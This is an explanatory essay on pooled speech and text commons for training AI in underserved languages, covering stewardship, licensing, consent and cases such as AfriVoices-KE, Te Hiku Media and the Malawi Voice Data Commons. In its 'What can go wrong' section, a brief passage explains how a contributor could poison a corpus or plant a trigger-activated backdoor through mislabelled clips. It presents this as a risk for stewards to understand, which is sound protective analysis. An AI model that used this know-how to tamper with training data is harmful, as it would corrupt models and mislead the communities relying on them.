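# Risks of pooled public data commons built to train AI models for underserved regions

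## What shared training corpora are and what can go wrong with them

A data commons is a pool of data held for shared use under rules set by a community or a public body. Many are meant for training AI models for underserved languages, which have too little usable digital text or speech to train good models by ordinary methods. In *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025), the GovLab counted 60 data commons suited to AI work, about a third of them devoted to culture, language and the preservation of knowledge. The count is almost certainly low because the group searched only in English.

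Every pool has contributors, who supply the speech, text or labels, and a steward, the body that holds the pool, sets its terms and is responsible for it. Most also attract outside developers, companies or laboratories that train models on the pool but do not belong to the community that supplied it.

### From a speaker in Kenya to a model

*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 3,005 hours of speech in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. The paper lists 4,677 speakers in its tables but 4,777 in its abstract.

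Suppose one of those people speaks Kikuyu. A local mobiliser, often a respected figure in the community, invites the speaker to take part. The speaker reads the project's terms, consents, and provides an ID and phone number for payment. A phone app then shows a written question or a photograph, most often about farming or food, checks the room for noise, and records up to 90 seconds of speech. A validator accepts or rejects the clip, a transcriber writes it out word for word, and a checker reviews the transcript. The speaker earns 2,000 Kenyan shillings (about $16) for each validated hour.

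The clip, with a number in place of the speaker's name, is now part of a corpus. Its stewards, Maseno University and its Kenyan partners, publish it through a host, Hugging Face, an American company whose website stores datasets and models for anyone to download. The stewards chose a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, that allows any reuse with credit, and a request form that tracks who takes a copy. The form is a light version of gated access, in which stewards release data only to users who identify themselves and accept terms or get approval.

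Developers then use the corpus to build models. At Microsoft Research Africa, Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, used it to fine-tune, or further train, three existing speech recognition models. Microsoft Research's *Paza* describes a later stage, in which the company put early Kikuyu and Swahili models on phones and farmers who tried them told the team which transcription errors got in their way most. Meta drew on African Next Voices, the wider project that includes the Kenyan corpus. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, list 7,200 hours from the project among the training data for a recogniser that covers more than 1,600 languages. An individual developer used the Dholuo recordings to train *Whisper-small-dholuo*, a small free model with a word error rate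 of 44%.

Of these parties, only the stewards and their staff deal with the speaker. A developer who wants to know who made a clip and what that person agreed to depends on the provenance record, which documents where each item came from, who supplied it and on what terms. A farmer using the phone has no access to that record.

### Why the web is not enough

Developers of large language models get most of their text by crawling the web, which costs far less than collecting it from people. There is little text to crawl in Kikuyu or Maasai. None of the 34 most used languages online is indigenous to Africa, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). *African languages for AI* (The Conversation, 2025), by the leaders of African Next Voices, attributes the shortage to decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, media and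 government. It also cites practical obstacles, such as missing keyboards, fonts and spell-checkers, which make these languages harder to write on a computer.

The language data available online is unbalanced. The speech collections that cover the most languages consist largely of Bible readings, and a model trained on little else will perform poorly on a call about a loan or a sick cow. Speech recognition also needs audio matched to a transcript, but more than 70% of the public datasets for Kenyan languages contain only text. Wanzare and colleagues note that more than 50 Kenyan languages have no public digital resources.

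So somebody has to record people, which is slow. The Kenyan team found that one validated hour of read speech took 800 to 1,000 sentences. Paying the speakers is the smaller part of the cost. Transcribers earned 5,000 shillings ($38) an hour, and the project also had to build an app, hire venues and pay recruiters. Muchai and colleagues' results on how many hours are enough differed by model. Meta's MMS, one of the three they tested, barely improved between 150 and 450 hours per language, while Microsoft's Phi-4 kept improving up to 300 hours in five of six languages.

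Few companies will pay for hundreds of hours of recorded Maasai speech on their own, because the costs are high and the paying market is small. With a pooled corpus, a funder or a community pays once, and every developer can use the result. The Kenyan recordings are decent evidence that this works, because a giant company and a lone hobbyist both quickly used them.

Pooling may be avoidable. Keren and colleagues built a version of Omnilingual ASR that can transcribe a language absent from its training data when given only a few recordings with transcripts. They concede that it cannot yet match a fully trained system, though, and it acquired this ability through training on a very large collection of pooled speech.

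### The main kinds of pool

Common Voice, which Mozilla started, is a platform where anyone with a browser can volunteer to read sentences aloud or vote on whether other people's clips are good. In December 2025, its collection of read speech contained 38,932 hours in 289 languages, of which volunteers had validated 25,886 hours (Mozilla Common Voice, *Release live*, 2025). Version 26 added another 598 hours (Mozilla Common Voice, *Release live*, June 2026). The amount of speech varies widely by language. Mozilla Data Collective lists the Zulu set in the December release at 7.57 megabytes, about the size of one or two songs.

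Masakhane is a research collective that builds datasets and models for African languages. It has no single corpus, so funding and targets are the best measures of its scale. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), shows $4,998,785 over 40 months, and the Masakhane African Languages Hub is paying for datasets in 50 languages.

A community archive is smaller than a pooled data commons and controls its data more tightly. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, looks after recordings in one language, decides who may use them, and has publicly objected to outside companies' use of Māori speech.

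Funders also commission collections directly. African Next Voices, funded mainly by the Gates Foundation with some money from Meta, has teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recording a total of 17 languages. For the newer LINGUA Africa, Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 projects covering more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages across 47 countries. The Masakhane African Languages Hub says they were chosen from over 800 applications. Each project can receive up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, and ICTworks notes that all of them must contribute openly licensed resources. Microsoft and Google's charitable arm are among the backers, so two companies that build speech and language models are helping to pay for data that they and everyone else will be free to train on.

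Finally, hosting platforms gather other people's pools in one place. In May, the Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced that one such platform, Mozilla Data Collective, would become a separate British company. It then had more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations in over 300 languages. Uploaders can now approve or refuse each request for their data, and the company plans to let them charge for it.

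Real pools tend to fall into more than one of these categories. *DhoNam* (Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, 2025) contains 51 hours of Dholuo speech. A Kenyan university centre stewards it, Mozilla Data Collective hosts it, and the Mozilla Foundation and a German development programme supported it. Dholuo speech is now available from three pools, each under a different licence.

### What can go wrong

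*Poisoning* means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how a model behaves. For example, a contributor could poison a pool by uploading hundreds of clips of one medicine's name, each transcribed as the name of another. A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted this way that appears only when the input contains a trigger the poisoner chose, such as a particular phrase. Researchers have produced both in experiments.

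*Contamination* is unintended bad data, such as machine translation, text in the wrong language or leaked test questions. In September 2026, for instance, a user complained on Mozilla's discussion forum about synthesized voices in the Russian part of Common Voice. Synthetic speech is not bad in itself. The *Luo Synthetic ASR Dataset* consists of artificial Dholuo speech and text, and is clearly labeled as such. The same clips would be contamination if someone mixed them into a pool of human recordings without the label. It may be impossible to tell from the clips alone whether this was a mistake or an attack. That makes it hard for a steward to respond, because a mistake calls for better instructions and an attack calls for excluding the contributor.

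A *licence* is a permission that the holder of rights in the data gives to users, and it normally covers a copy wherever that copy goes. A *contract* is an agreement that generally binds only those who made it. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) uses both for its recordings of Hill Mari, a language of Russia. It releases them under CC0, which gives up the rights in them as far as the law allows, but it also forbids downloaders to re-host or re-share the files. Someone who accepts those terms and then re-shares the files breaks an agreement with the platform, but a stranger who finds the files on another website never made that agreement, and CC0 leaves little else to enforce.

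*Benefit capture* happens when an outside party gains most of the value of a shared resource while its suppliers gain little. An example would be a firm that trained a model on AfriVoices-KE, sold transcription to Kenyan banks and gave nothing back. The licence would allow this if the firm gave credit. It is harder to say whether any real case fits the definition. Meta trained models on African Next Voices, but it had helped to fund the project, and it released the models for anyone to use.

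### How scarcity changes the risks

All of these failures can happen to English data too, but in an underserved language a single failure does more damage and people are less likely to notice it.

One problem is that sources are few. For *PazaBench*, a test of 52 speech recognition models on 39 African languages, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) combined six public corpora into 60 pairings of a dataset with a language, so at least 18 of the languages rely on a single corpus. All six corpora come from projects that also supplied training data for Omnilingual ASR, the Meta model family with the best scores. Separate test portions should keep test data out of training, but the Nigerian corpus NaijaVoices has no official test portion, so *PazaBench* uses its own 3% sample. Meta may well have trained on some of those clips. A consistent fault in a corpus, such as one word always spelled wrongly,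 will also appear in both the training and test data, and a model that reproduces it will score well.

Each contributor also has more influence on a small corpus, so one careless or hostile person can do far more damage to a model trained on it. The English part of Common Voice has 3,766 hours from 99,724 speakers, according to its *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) datasheet, an average of a little over two minutes each. The Hill Mari part has 37 hours from 60 speakers, an average of 37 minutes each.

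A shared corpus can also have too few reviewers. DhoNam had seven for 26,091 clips, or more than 3,700 each. In June 2026, about a quarter of Common Voice's read speech and 40% of its spontaneous speech was still awaiting review. Sudden growth seems to contribute more to such backlogs than small size does. Volunteers have validated 91% of the Hill Mari recordings but only 73% of the English. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026) found that the Pashto collection grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 hours at the end of 2025, when only 975.89 hours had passed validation.

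Software can't easily make up for missing reviewers, because the automatic filters that catch bad data are themselves models that have to work in the language being collected. Keren and colleagues removed mismatched audio and transcripts with a recogniser trained on data they already had, a method that works less well when there is less data. AfriVoices-KE's automatic checks covered noise and clip length, and people had to catch speech in the wrong language. Its validators gave language mismatch as the reason for 0.06% of rejections. That could mean that nearly everyone spoke the right language, or that validators were mostly listening for noise. Meta's results are a reason to be cautious about the low figure. When Meta asked a second set of speakers to check small samples of its commissioned recordings in 206 languages, they found material under the wrong language code in 20 of the languages.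 The samples contained no more than five audio files and ten transcripts per language, too few for a good estimate of how much of the data was wrong, but they show that such errors got past paid collectors.

When contributors are paid, the steward knows who they are, which is an advantage over an open website. AfriVoices-KE took ID numbers and recruited through people who knew the community, so anonymous sabotage would have been difficult. But hourly pay can tempt speakers to let someone else record for them, and the project had to warn them against it.

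Last, there may be little other data to use if a pool turns out to be bad. Without AfriVoices-KE's 521 hours of Kalenjin, a developer would be left with sets like the 29.88-hour one in *Voice of a Continent* (2025), a survey of African speech data. A second source matters as much for checking a model as for training it. The Microsoft team added 38 hours of speech about farming to 200 hours of general Kikuyu and retrained its models. MMS's errors fell from 33 characters per hundred to 21 on held-out clips from the same farming collection, but rose from 32 to 56 on a private set of Kikuyu farming recordings from elsewhere. The researchers don't report any tampering, and they found the problem only because they happened to have the private set, which was never part of the pool.

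## Deciding who holds and governs the corpus

The steward writes the consent form, picks the licence and deals with bad data, so a project has to choose its steward before settling much else. What a steward calls itself matters less than who can change the terms, who pays, who can remove whom, and what happens to the data if the steward closes or is bought.

### Forms a steward can take

A steward can be a company, a research collective, a community organisation, a data trust, a data cooperative, a ministry or a platform shared by several states. In a data trust, trustees hold rights in the data and have a legal duty to use them for someone else's benefit. In a data cooperative, the contributors are members and elect the board. The table shows the usual arrangement for each form, though a founding document or contract can change any of it.

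| Steward | Who can change the terms | Who pays | Who can remove whom | If it closes or changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform company | The company, within its contracts with uploaders | Investors or a founding donor, later customers | Shareholders remove directors; the company removes uploaders | A buyer takes over the platform; uploaders keep the rights their contract left them |
| Research collective | Whoever leads the project | Grants | Often nobody has formal power to remove anyone | Copies may stay online with nobody in charge |
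| Community organisation | Its board | Grants, sales and local income | Members remove the board, if the constitution lets them | The constitution may name a successor |
| Data trust | Trustees, within the trust deed | Grants or user fees | A court, or a person the deed names, removes trustees | New trustees take over for the same purpose |
| Data cooperative | Members, by vote | Members, users or grants | Members remove the board | Members vote on where the data goes |
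| Ministry | The minister or parliament | Taxpayers | The government replaces officials; contributors have only their vote in elections | Another agency inherits the data |
| Platform shared between states | The states, by agreement | The host state or all members | A state can leave, but the others can rarely expel it | The host state keeps the servers unless the agreement provides otherwise |

A research collective can gather a lot of data and then dissolve. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) describes BigScience, in which more than 1,000 people worked together for a year and assembled 1.6 terabytes of text in 49 languages. Someone has to look after such a corpus after its makers return to their regular jobs. Masakhane has a foundation that receives its grants, so there is at least a legal body to hold responsible.

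A ministry has powers that a charity lacks. Finland's health data authority, Findata, issues permits to researchers and gives them aggregated data inside a secure computing system. Speech models need individual recordings, so a ministry couldn't copy the Finnish arrangement exactly, but it could require developers to train on the ministry's machines instead of downloading the audio.

Trusts and cooperatives look best in the table because someone outside the management can remove the people in charge, but they also have the least evidence supporting them. Tarkowski and Warso recommend that data commons have a trusted institution and mention both forms, but their examples are Te Hiku Media, BigScience and the Wikimedia Foundation, none of which is a data trust or a cooperative.

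### Six principles as yes-or-no questions

Tarkowski and Warso of Open Future, a European think tank, argue that open sharing without safeguards tends to favour whoever already has the most money and computing power. They propose six principles for governing a dataset as a commons, and a community can turn each one into a question for a prospective steward.

1. **Share as much as possible while keeping necessary restrictions.** Can the steward give a written reason for every restriction on access?
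2. **Be transparent and document the data.** Can an outsider find out where the data came from and how people collected it?
3. **Respect the choices of data subjects and creators.** Can a contributor agree to one use and refuse another?
4. **Protect the commons.** Must a company that profits from the data give something back?
5. **Ensure quality.** Does the steward check for errors and bias, and label machine-made material?
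6. **Establish a trusted institution and involve the community.** Can the community block a decision by the steward?

The last question is stricter than Tarkowski and Warso's original standard, which is that a community should share in managing the data "in some capacity". A committee that only gives advice would meet that standard. A steward can also have good reasons for answering no. For AfriVoices-KE, the answer to the fourth question is no because its licence requires only credit, but that licence let Meta and a hobbyist start using the recordings without negotiating.

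A community should also ask whether contributors can remove the people in charge and whether a written rule determines who gets the data if the steward shuts down, because the principles cover neither.

### Mozilla Data Collective's new legal form

In September 2025, Mozilla Data Collective's *Privacy Policy* (2025) still described the platform as "a project of the Mozilla Foundation". By May 2026 it was a "mission-locked British company". The Mozilla Foundation had committed up to $10 million and already spent half of it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026), the organisation wanted to avoid both the difficulty nonprofits have paying for infrastructure at scale and the pressure on venture-backed companies to put growth ahead of communities.

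British law offers several ways to make a company "mission-locked". A community interest company has an asset lock, which limits payments to owners and sends leftover assets to a similar body. An ordinary company can write a purpose into its articles, but shareholders with 75% of the votes can normally rewrite them unless someone else holds a veto. The Mozilla Foundation did not name the method when it announced the change. Mozilla Data Collective's chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told SiliconANGLE only that the purpose is part of the governance structure "at multiple levels". Uploaders therefore can't tell how hard it would be for a future owner to drop the mission.

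Lewis-Jong also said, "If we don't hit our mission stage gates, we don't get to exist." That sounds like a real constraint on management, which the foundation presumably applies. The company and the foundation remain close. One of the company's directors sat on the foundation's board from 2023 to 2026, according to a biography published by Mozilla. Uploaders get some protection if the foundation keeps its values and its money, but a locked purpose doesn't by itself give them a vote.

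For uploaders, the contract probably matters more than the company's form. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) predate the separate company. Under those terms, uploaders own their datasets and choose the licence. Mozilla can change the terms, but unless the law requires the change, it needs an uploader's consent for any material change that would unreasonably disadvantage them. It can also close the platform without notice, and it caps its liability at $100 for uploaders who pay nothing.

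Under its terms, Mozilla gets an exclusive right to host the dataset unless the uploader opts out on the upload form. The terms also ban data that someone could reasonably use to create biometric identifiers, unless Mozilla approves it in writing, and Mozilla may remove banned data without notice. A voice recording can identify its speaker, so a careful uploader of speech data would get that approval first and keep a complete copy elsewhere.

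### The Global AI Impact Commons

Governments have been much vaguer about how they would share a commons. In the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, they "take note of" the Global AI Impact Commons "as a voluntary initiative" to help successful uses of AI spread between regions. An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration lists 89 endorsers, including China, the United States and the European Union, though other counts give 91 or 92. None of the endorsers promised the commons any money or data.

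Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), who work at Carnegie India, a contributor to the initiative, make the case for it in *For People, Planet, and Progress*. The Commons is a repository of case studies, not a pool of training data. Singh and colleagues argue that countries with similar problems keep running separate pilots because nobody records what worked in a form that others can use. Each entry therefore lists a project's results, its partners, and the money and staff it needed. Their example is Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that now has pilots in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law history. Singh and colleagues accept that the repository needs a permanent institution and stable funding, and they want it to include failures.

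Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, warn of "commonswashing", in which the language of a commons makes extraction look like sharing. A small country pays to create open data, companies with far more computing power train on it, and the models end up in closed products. They argue that a collection anyone can copy becomes a commons only when communities help govern it and receive some of the value. They note that recent trade agreements impose firm obligations on data flows and intellectual property, while the summit declaration imposes none in return. They prefer data trusts, cooperatives and unions that can negotiate with developers.

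They are right about the declaration, since promising to take note of something doesn't commit a government to any action. The extraction argument is weaker against this repository because a write-up of a courtroom tool contains little that a company could use for training. It would apply fully if governments put national speech corpora on the same platform before deciding who could refuse a developer access.

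### The Malawi Voice Data Commons

The Malawi Voice Data Commons has a far more detailed plan for community control. Rural Malawians would call a toll-free number from a basic phone to report emergencies in their own language, and the project would build speech datasets for training AI. Two New York University researchers lead the project, with partners including Mozilla and the UN Development Programme. NYU Steinhardt's *Data Commons* reports that the pilot was awarded $100,000 by a programme run by Microsoft and the GovLab.

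Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (2026) describes a system in which traditional authorities, or chiefs, decide on cultural content and community participation. They also lead committees of women's leaders, youth representatives, religious leaders and educators, which meet monthly to review how the system is working. Communities own the data and can ask for its deletion. By 2027, Malawian universities are to own and run the equipment, the government is to pay the running costs, and communities are to keep control of governance. New York University and Mozilla would then only give support.

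Portulans, where one of the project's leaders is a senior fellow, also credits the system with cutting emergency response times from 72 hours to 6. That reduction can only be a target, because participants at a workshop on 29 June 2026 were still deciding which emergencies the platform should cover (University of Malawi, *UNIMA Joins Global Partners to Develop AI-Powered Emergency Reporting Platform*, 2026). Neither institution reports a committee refusing a use of the data, so the committees' power is also untested.

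### How governance fails

A committee may represent only part of its community. According to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, Malawi's rules for area development committees allow a chief to supervise but not to chair. The government does little to enforce those rules, and membership and chairs vary across the country. The voice project gives chiefs a leading role that they cannot formally hold on these committees. This could make recruitment easier, but someone with a complaint about a chief's family may not want that chief reviewing the system.

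Participation can also turn into unpaid work. In *Discursive Construction of Citizen Participation in Democratic Decentralisation Discourses in Malawi*, Chiweza (2021) found that communities had come to understand participation as giving labour and materials to building projects, more than as influencing decisions. A speech project would repeat this pattern if its committees mainly recruited speakers. Warning signs would include a year of committee minutes that record no refusals, or a committee whose members differ sharply from the contributors in age, sex or dialect.

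State access is a more serious danger for the Malawi corpus than for a corpus of read sentences, because callers are expected to report corruption, land disputes and sexual harassment, and the system will pass reports to "relevant authorities". Some callers will accuse officials of the government that is due to pay the running costs. Malawi passed a Data Protection Act in 2024 and set up an authority in 2025, but Kainja (2025), in *Surveillance, privacy, and civil society*, judges enforcement weak and describes continuing surveillance. The project plans to remove personal information automatically, but in a small village the caller's voice or the details of a land dispute may still identify them. The plan also sends recordings to New York University's computers for heavier processing, so a second country's courts and police could also seek access to them.

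The risk of depending on a funder is easier to foresee, because grants have end dates. Méndez de Andés and Sonmez, in *Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem*, drew on 28 interviews in 12 countries and warned against relying exclusively on outside money. Their interviewees worked on government data, science and graphic design rather than speech, but a speech corpus also needs someone every year to correct errors and answer contributors. The nonprofit CLEAR Global began working in northeast Nigeria in 2017, but that work has been on standby since June 2025 (an evaluation of it is listed on the page for the *Shuwa Arabic voice dataset*). A funder can also limit a community's choices from the start by requiring an open licence. Malawi's planned handover would shift dependence from donors to the state.

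Even a well-run national committee cannot fully control access to recordings of a language that crosses borders. People speak Chichewa in Zambia and Mozambique as well as Malawi, and a Malawian committee has no authority over recordings made elsewhere. A developer it turns away can look for a supplier in another country, and may soon find one in Malawi too. Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026) reports a separate project, with Gates Foundation money, to train AI models in Chichewa. If the two projects offer different terms, developers will probably choose the less demanding ones.

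### A worked example in two countries

Suppose a project plans a corpus of Chitumbuka, which has speakers in Malawi and Zambia. It recruits 900 contributors in Malawi and 300 in Zambia and sets up a cooperative with all 1,200 as members. Each country's members elect a committee and half of the board.

If every decision went to a simple vote, the Malawians, with 75% of the votes, could win every time. If the cooperative instead required a majority in each country, 150 Zambians, an eighth of the membership, could block any decision, even a spelling correction. A sensible compromise is to require a majority in each country only for decisions that are hard to undo.

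| Decision | Who decides | Check on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, dialect labels and acceptance of recordings | Each committee, for its own country | A joint panel settles labels that both countries use |
| Access under the existing licence | Staff | Either committee can suspend an approval for 30 days |
| Budget and pay | The board | Members see the accounts; funders have no vote |
| A new licence or an exclusive deal | All members | A majority in each country |
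| Removal of a board member | Members in the country that elected that person | Staff and funders cannot overrule them |
| A state's request for a speaker's identity | The committee in the speaker's country, with a lawyer | No disclosure without a court order |
| Closure or sale | All members | A majority in each country; a university in each holds a copy under the old terms |

Now a bank offers to pay for exclusive use of the recordings. In Malawi 700 members vote yes, and in Zambia 100 do. Two-thirds of all members support the offer, but it fails because less than two-thirds of the Zambian members do. The old licence stays in force, and the bank can use the corpus on the same terms as everyone else.

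The rule on speakers' identities is less secure because a committee can insist on a court order but can't lawfully ignore one. The cooperative would protect speakers better by deleting the file linking names to recordings once it has paid everyone, and giving each speaker a private code to claim their recordings later. But a speaker who loses the code may be unable to withdraw a recording or collect a later payment.

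## Obtaining consent from speakers and communities

A steward may need three separate permissions to use the recordings in a speech corpus, often from different parties. The speaker consents to the recording and to particular uses of it. Permission to copy comes from the copyright holder, which may be the radio station that made the recording or the newspaper whose sentences the speaker read aloud. A community may also claim authority over songs, stories and knowledge that its members share.

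If an elder tells a clan's origin story on local radio, the elder's consent doesn't let a developer copy the station's recording. A licence from the station covers the copyright, but the elder agreed only to a broadcast, and the station can't agree to a synthetic copy of the elder's voice on the elder's behalf. Neither can consent for the clan, which may have rules about who tells the story and when. Even if the clan's council approves, the developer still needs the agreement of the elder and the station.

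Community authority usually has the weakest legal backing of the three. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) cites Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to control cultural heritage and oral traditions. But a declaration doesn't bind governments as a treaty does. Kenya has gone further with a 2016 act requiring a community's prior informed consent before outsiders exploit its traditional knowledge or cultural expressions. The act would plausibly cover the origin story, but probably not a farmer's remarks about the price of maize.

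### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, belongs collectively to five tribes. In May 2013 it met elders and other native speakers, who agreed that it should put its recordings online for tribal members, 84% of whom live outside the Far North. It built its own platform because it believed uploading to services such as Google's meant giving up rights to the material.

Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so Te Hiku set out to build a speech recogniser. It first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post on the blog of Nvidia, whose chips Te Hiku uses. Because the elders alone couldn't supply enough speech, Te Hiku ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori, in 2018. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read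 over 200,000 phrases, producing over 300 hours of labelled speech, about seven minutes per person. They gave it under the Kaitiakitanga licence, which makes Te Hiku a guardian of the data, not its owner.

The campaign shows that consulting a community first need not make collection slow. But Te Hiku had been broadcasting in Māori for more than 25 years, and a new project can't expect the same trust. In Kenya, Wanzare and colleagues met scepticism about their intentions, and many participants were uneasy about giving ID and phone numbers.

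In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio, including 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what the campaign collected. The true amount of Māori may be lower, because OpenAI sorted the audio by language automatically and found that much of what had been labelled Welsh was English. OpenAI scraped the audio from the web rather than taking it from a data commons, so the dispute that followed was not about a breach of the campaign's terms.

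Whisper was not very good at Māori. On FLEURS, a test of read sentences, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the model, reports a word error rate of 45.7% for the large version and 38.5% for its successor. The successor's rate for Spanish was 3.0%. Lee says Te Hiku's own recogniser is 92% accurate, but that figure comes from a different test, so it isn't directly comparable with Whisper's.

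In a blog post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), Te Hiku's staff objected to the model, mainly asking where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build and release a model from that data (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th February 2023*). Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Chandran that such tools could help revive Indigenous languages, but that it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organisation release one (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). Te Hiku had already turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment.

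Te Hiku also tested Whisper by fine-tuning it on recordings held under Te Hiku's own licence. The error rate fell significantly, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a brief summary of the post, and the new version punctuated its transcripts and followed the speakers' exact words more closely. Te Hiku still refused on ethical grounds to put such a model into service. It evidently gave up some accuracy by refusing, but the summary includes no error rates, so it is hard to say how much.

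On the Hugging Face page for one version of Whisper, a user asked for the model to be retrained without Māori (mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*). Another user replied that only OpenAI could do this, because nobody else had the dataset, and suggested blocking Whisper from using Māori as an output language. That would stop the model transcribing Māori but leave what it had learned in place. A user called mahelona, presumably Te Hiku's chief technology officer, answered that Te Hiku didn't want access to the data but wanted to know what it was, where it came from and how OpenAI obtained it.

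That request is hard to dispute, because nobody can check any of the three permissions for a recording without knowing which recording it is. Te Hiku's claim to authority is more debatable. Many people post Māori speech online, some of whom may be happy for developers to use it, and a broadcaster owned by five tribes can't speak for every Māori speaker. Jones held that the communities the data came from should decide, which leaves open how they would do so for audio scattered across the web.

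### The DhoNam workshops

Common Voice normally releases recordings under CC0, and the Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice* page acknowledges that some communities with a history of being exploited object to these unrestricted terms. In 2025 the foundation paid for a pilot in which Dholuo speakers in Kenya would help to write their own terms. Lilian Wanzare, who also led AfriVoices-KE, ran the pilot.

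In the captions of the Internet Governance Forum panel *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (IGF, 2025), a speaker who is probably Wanzare recalls asking people what they wanted from the use of their language in AI. They replied that it was "just my language", but became much more interested once the organisers explained what developers could build with it.

Maseno University's *Common Voice* describes a workshop where Dholuo speakers, linguists, lawyers and AI researchers compared licences and chose the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which requires more of users in rich countries. The team then recorded 59 speakers for the DhoNam corpus in October and November 2025. The Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence reports that contributors learned about the intended use and the licence before agreeing to take part.

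Tarkowski (2026) reports in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* that Chijioke Okorie, one of NOODL's two designers, found in an exercise with researchers that many used open licences without fully understanding them. When researchers don't understand a licence, the speakers they recruit are unlikely to understand it either.

It is less clear how freely the community chose the licence. Melissa Omino, NOODL's other designer, facilitated the workshop. There is no sign that she pressed anyone to pick NOODL, but an independent facilitator would have made the choice more convincing. Tarkowski writes that the dataset's creators decided to adopt NOODL, while the Maseno centre says only that community representatives "helped determine" the licence. Neither mentions a vote or any disagreement.

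Even a unanimous decision at the workshops would have applied only to DhoNam. The other two pools of Dholuo data, AfriVoices-KE and the Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, have looser terms. The workshops gave contributors a worthwhile say over their own recordings, but they didn't give the community of more than four million Dholuo speakers control of the language.

DhoNam's terms also leave contributors unsure about text-to-speech. They forbid cloning a speaker's voice or training a model that imitates it, yet the list of intended uses includes training text-to-speech systems, which produce artificial voices. A developer could perhaps satisfy both statements by blending many speakers into a voice that resembles none of them, but a contributor who agreed to both could reasonably have understood them in several ways.

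### Recordings made before anyone thought of training

Radio stations hold large amounts of natural speech in languages with little other data, much of it recorded before anyone imagined using it to train a model. Te Hiku's archive includes about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some of whom were born in the late 19th century and can no longer be asked for consent.

Te Hiku had owners and elders to consult. The 2013 meeting approved online access for the community, not model training, so it mattered that staff went back to the elders before collecting speech for the recogniser. A commercial station may have no comparable group to consult. Its presenters probably signed contracts, but people who called in to its shows may not have agreed to any terms.

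Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) shows how easily a dataset can address ownership while overlooking the speakers' consent. The collection has over 350 short English-language clips from four stations in northern Uganda, and recordings in Acholi, Lango and other local languages are due to follow. Its description states that the audio remains the broadcasters' property and that Amara Hub does not redistribute the originals, although the page offers 180 megabytes of MP3 files. The description does not mention whether the people on air agreed to this use. The NOODL license can set terms for whoever downloads the clips, but it can't replace the speakers' consent.

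A steward with a similar archive could start by asking presenters and regular guests for consent, since they are easy to find. For everyone else, the station could announce the plan on air for several weeks and give people a simple way to object. Because silence is not consent, this safeguard is weaker and suits only low-risk material such as weather reports and farming advice. Calls about illness, crime or family disputes should stay out unless the caller agrees. If a speaker has died, the steward can ask the family for permission to use the voice and the community for permission to use any shared stories.

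### Can anyone consent to unknown uses?

Some critics would say that no speaker can give informed consent to unrestricted release. Informed consent requires understanding how a recording may be used, but unrestricted release lets anyone use it for any purpose, including ones nobody has invented yet. Someone who read sentences for a website in 2018 probably expected to improve speech recognition, and had little reason to expect software that can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio.

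Medical researchers face the same problem when they store blood and tissue, and many use broad consent. A donor agrees to a general range of research, and a committee then reviews each project. The preamble to the EU's data protection law accepts a version of this for science, because researchers often can't name every purpose in advance. Broad consent would work well for a corpus with gated access, where the steward can refuse a request. It does little to justify releasing data under CC0, since no committee can review what people do with files that anyone may copy.

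The argument that speakers can knowingly accept the open-ended risks of open release is a good one for a well-informed volunteer who reads out dull sentences. It is much less convincing for someone who needs the money, talks freely about family life and has never heard a cloned voice. A defender of open release could argue that people accept such risks all the time, as an author does in publishing a book without being able to foresee everything readers will do with it. The defender could add that most adults can understand the sentence "anyone may do anything with this, and we can't predict what".

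Omino would instead give the community a say in the decision. At the IGF panel, she argued that ownership and consent are completely different, and that individual consent is not enough when data affects a whole community. She proposed consulting the community before asking individuals, reconfirming permission over time, and letting the community veto harmful uses. The owners can then consider each new use when it appears, so nobody has to predict every use in advance.

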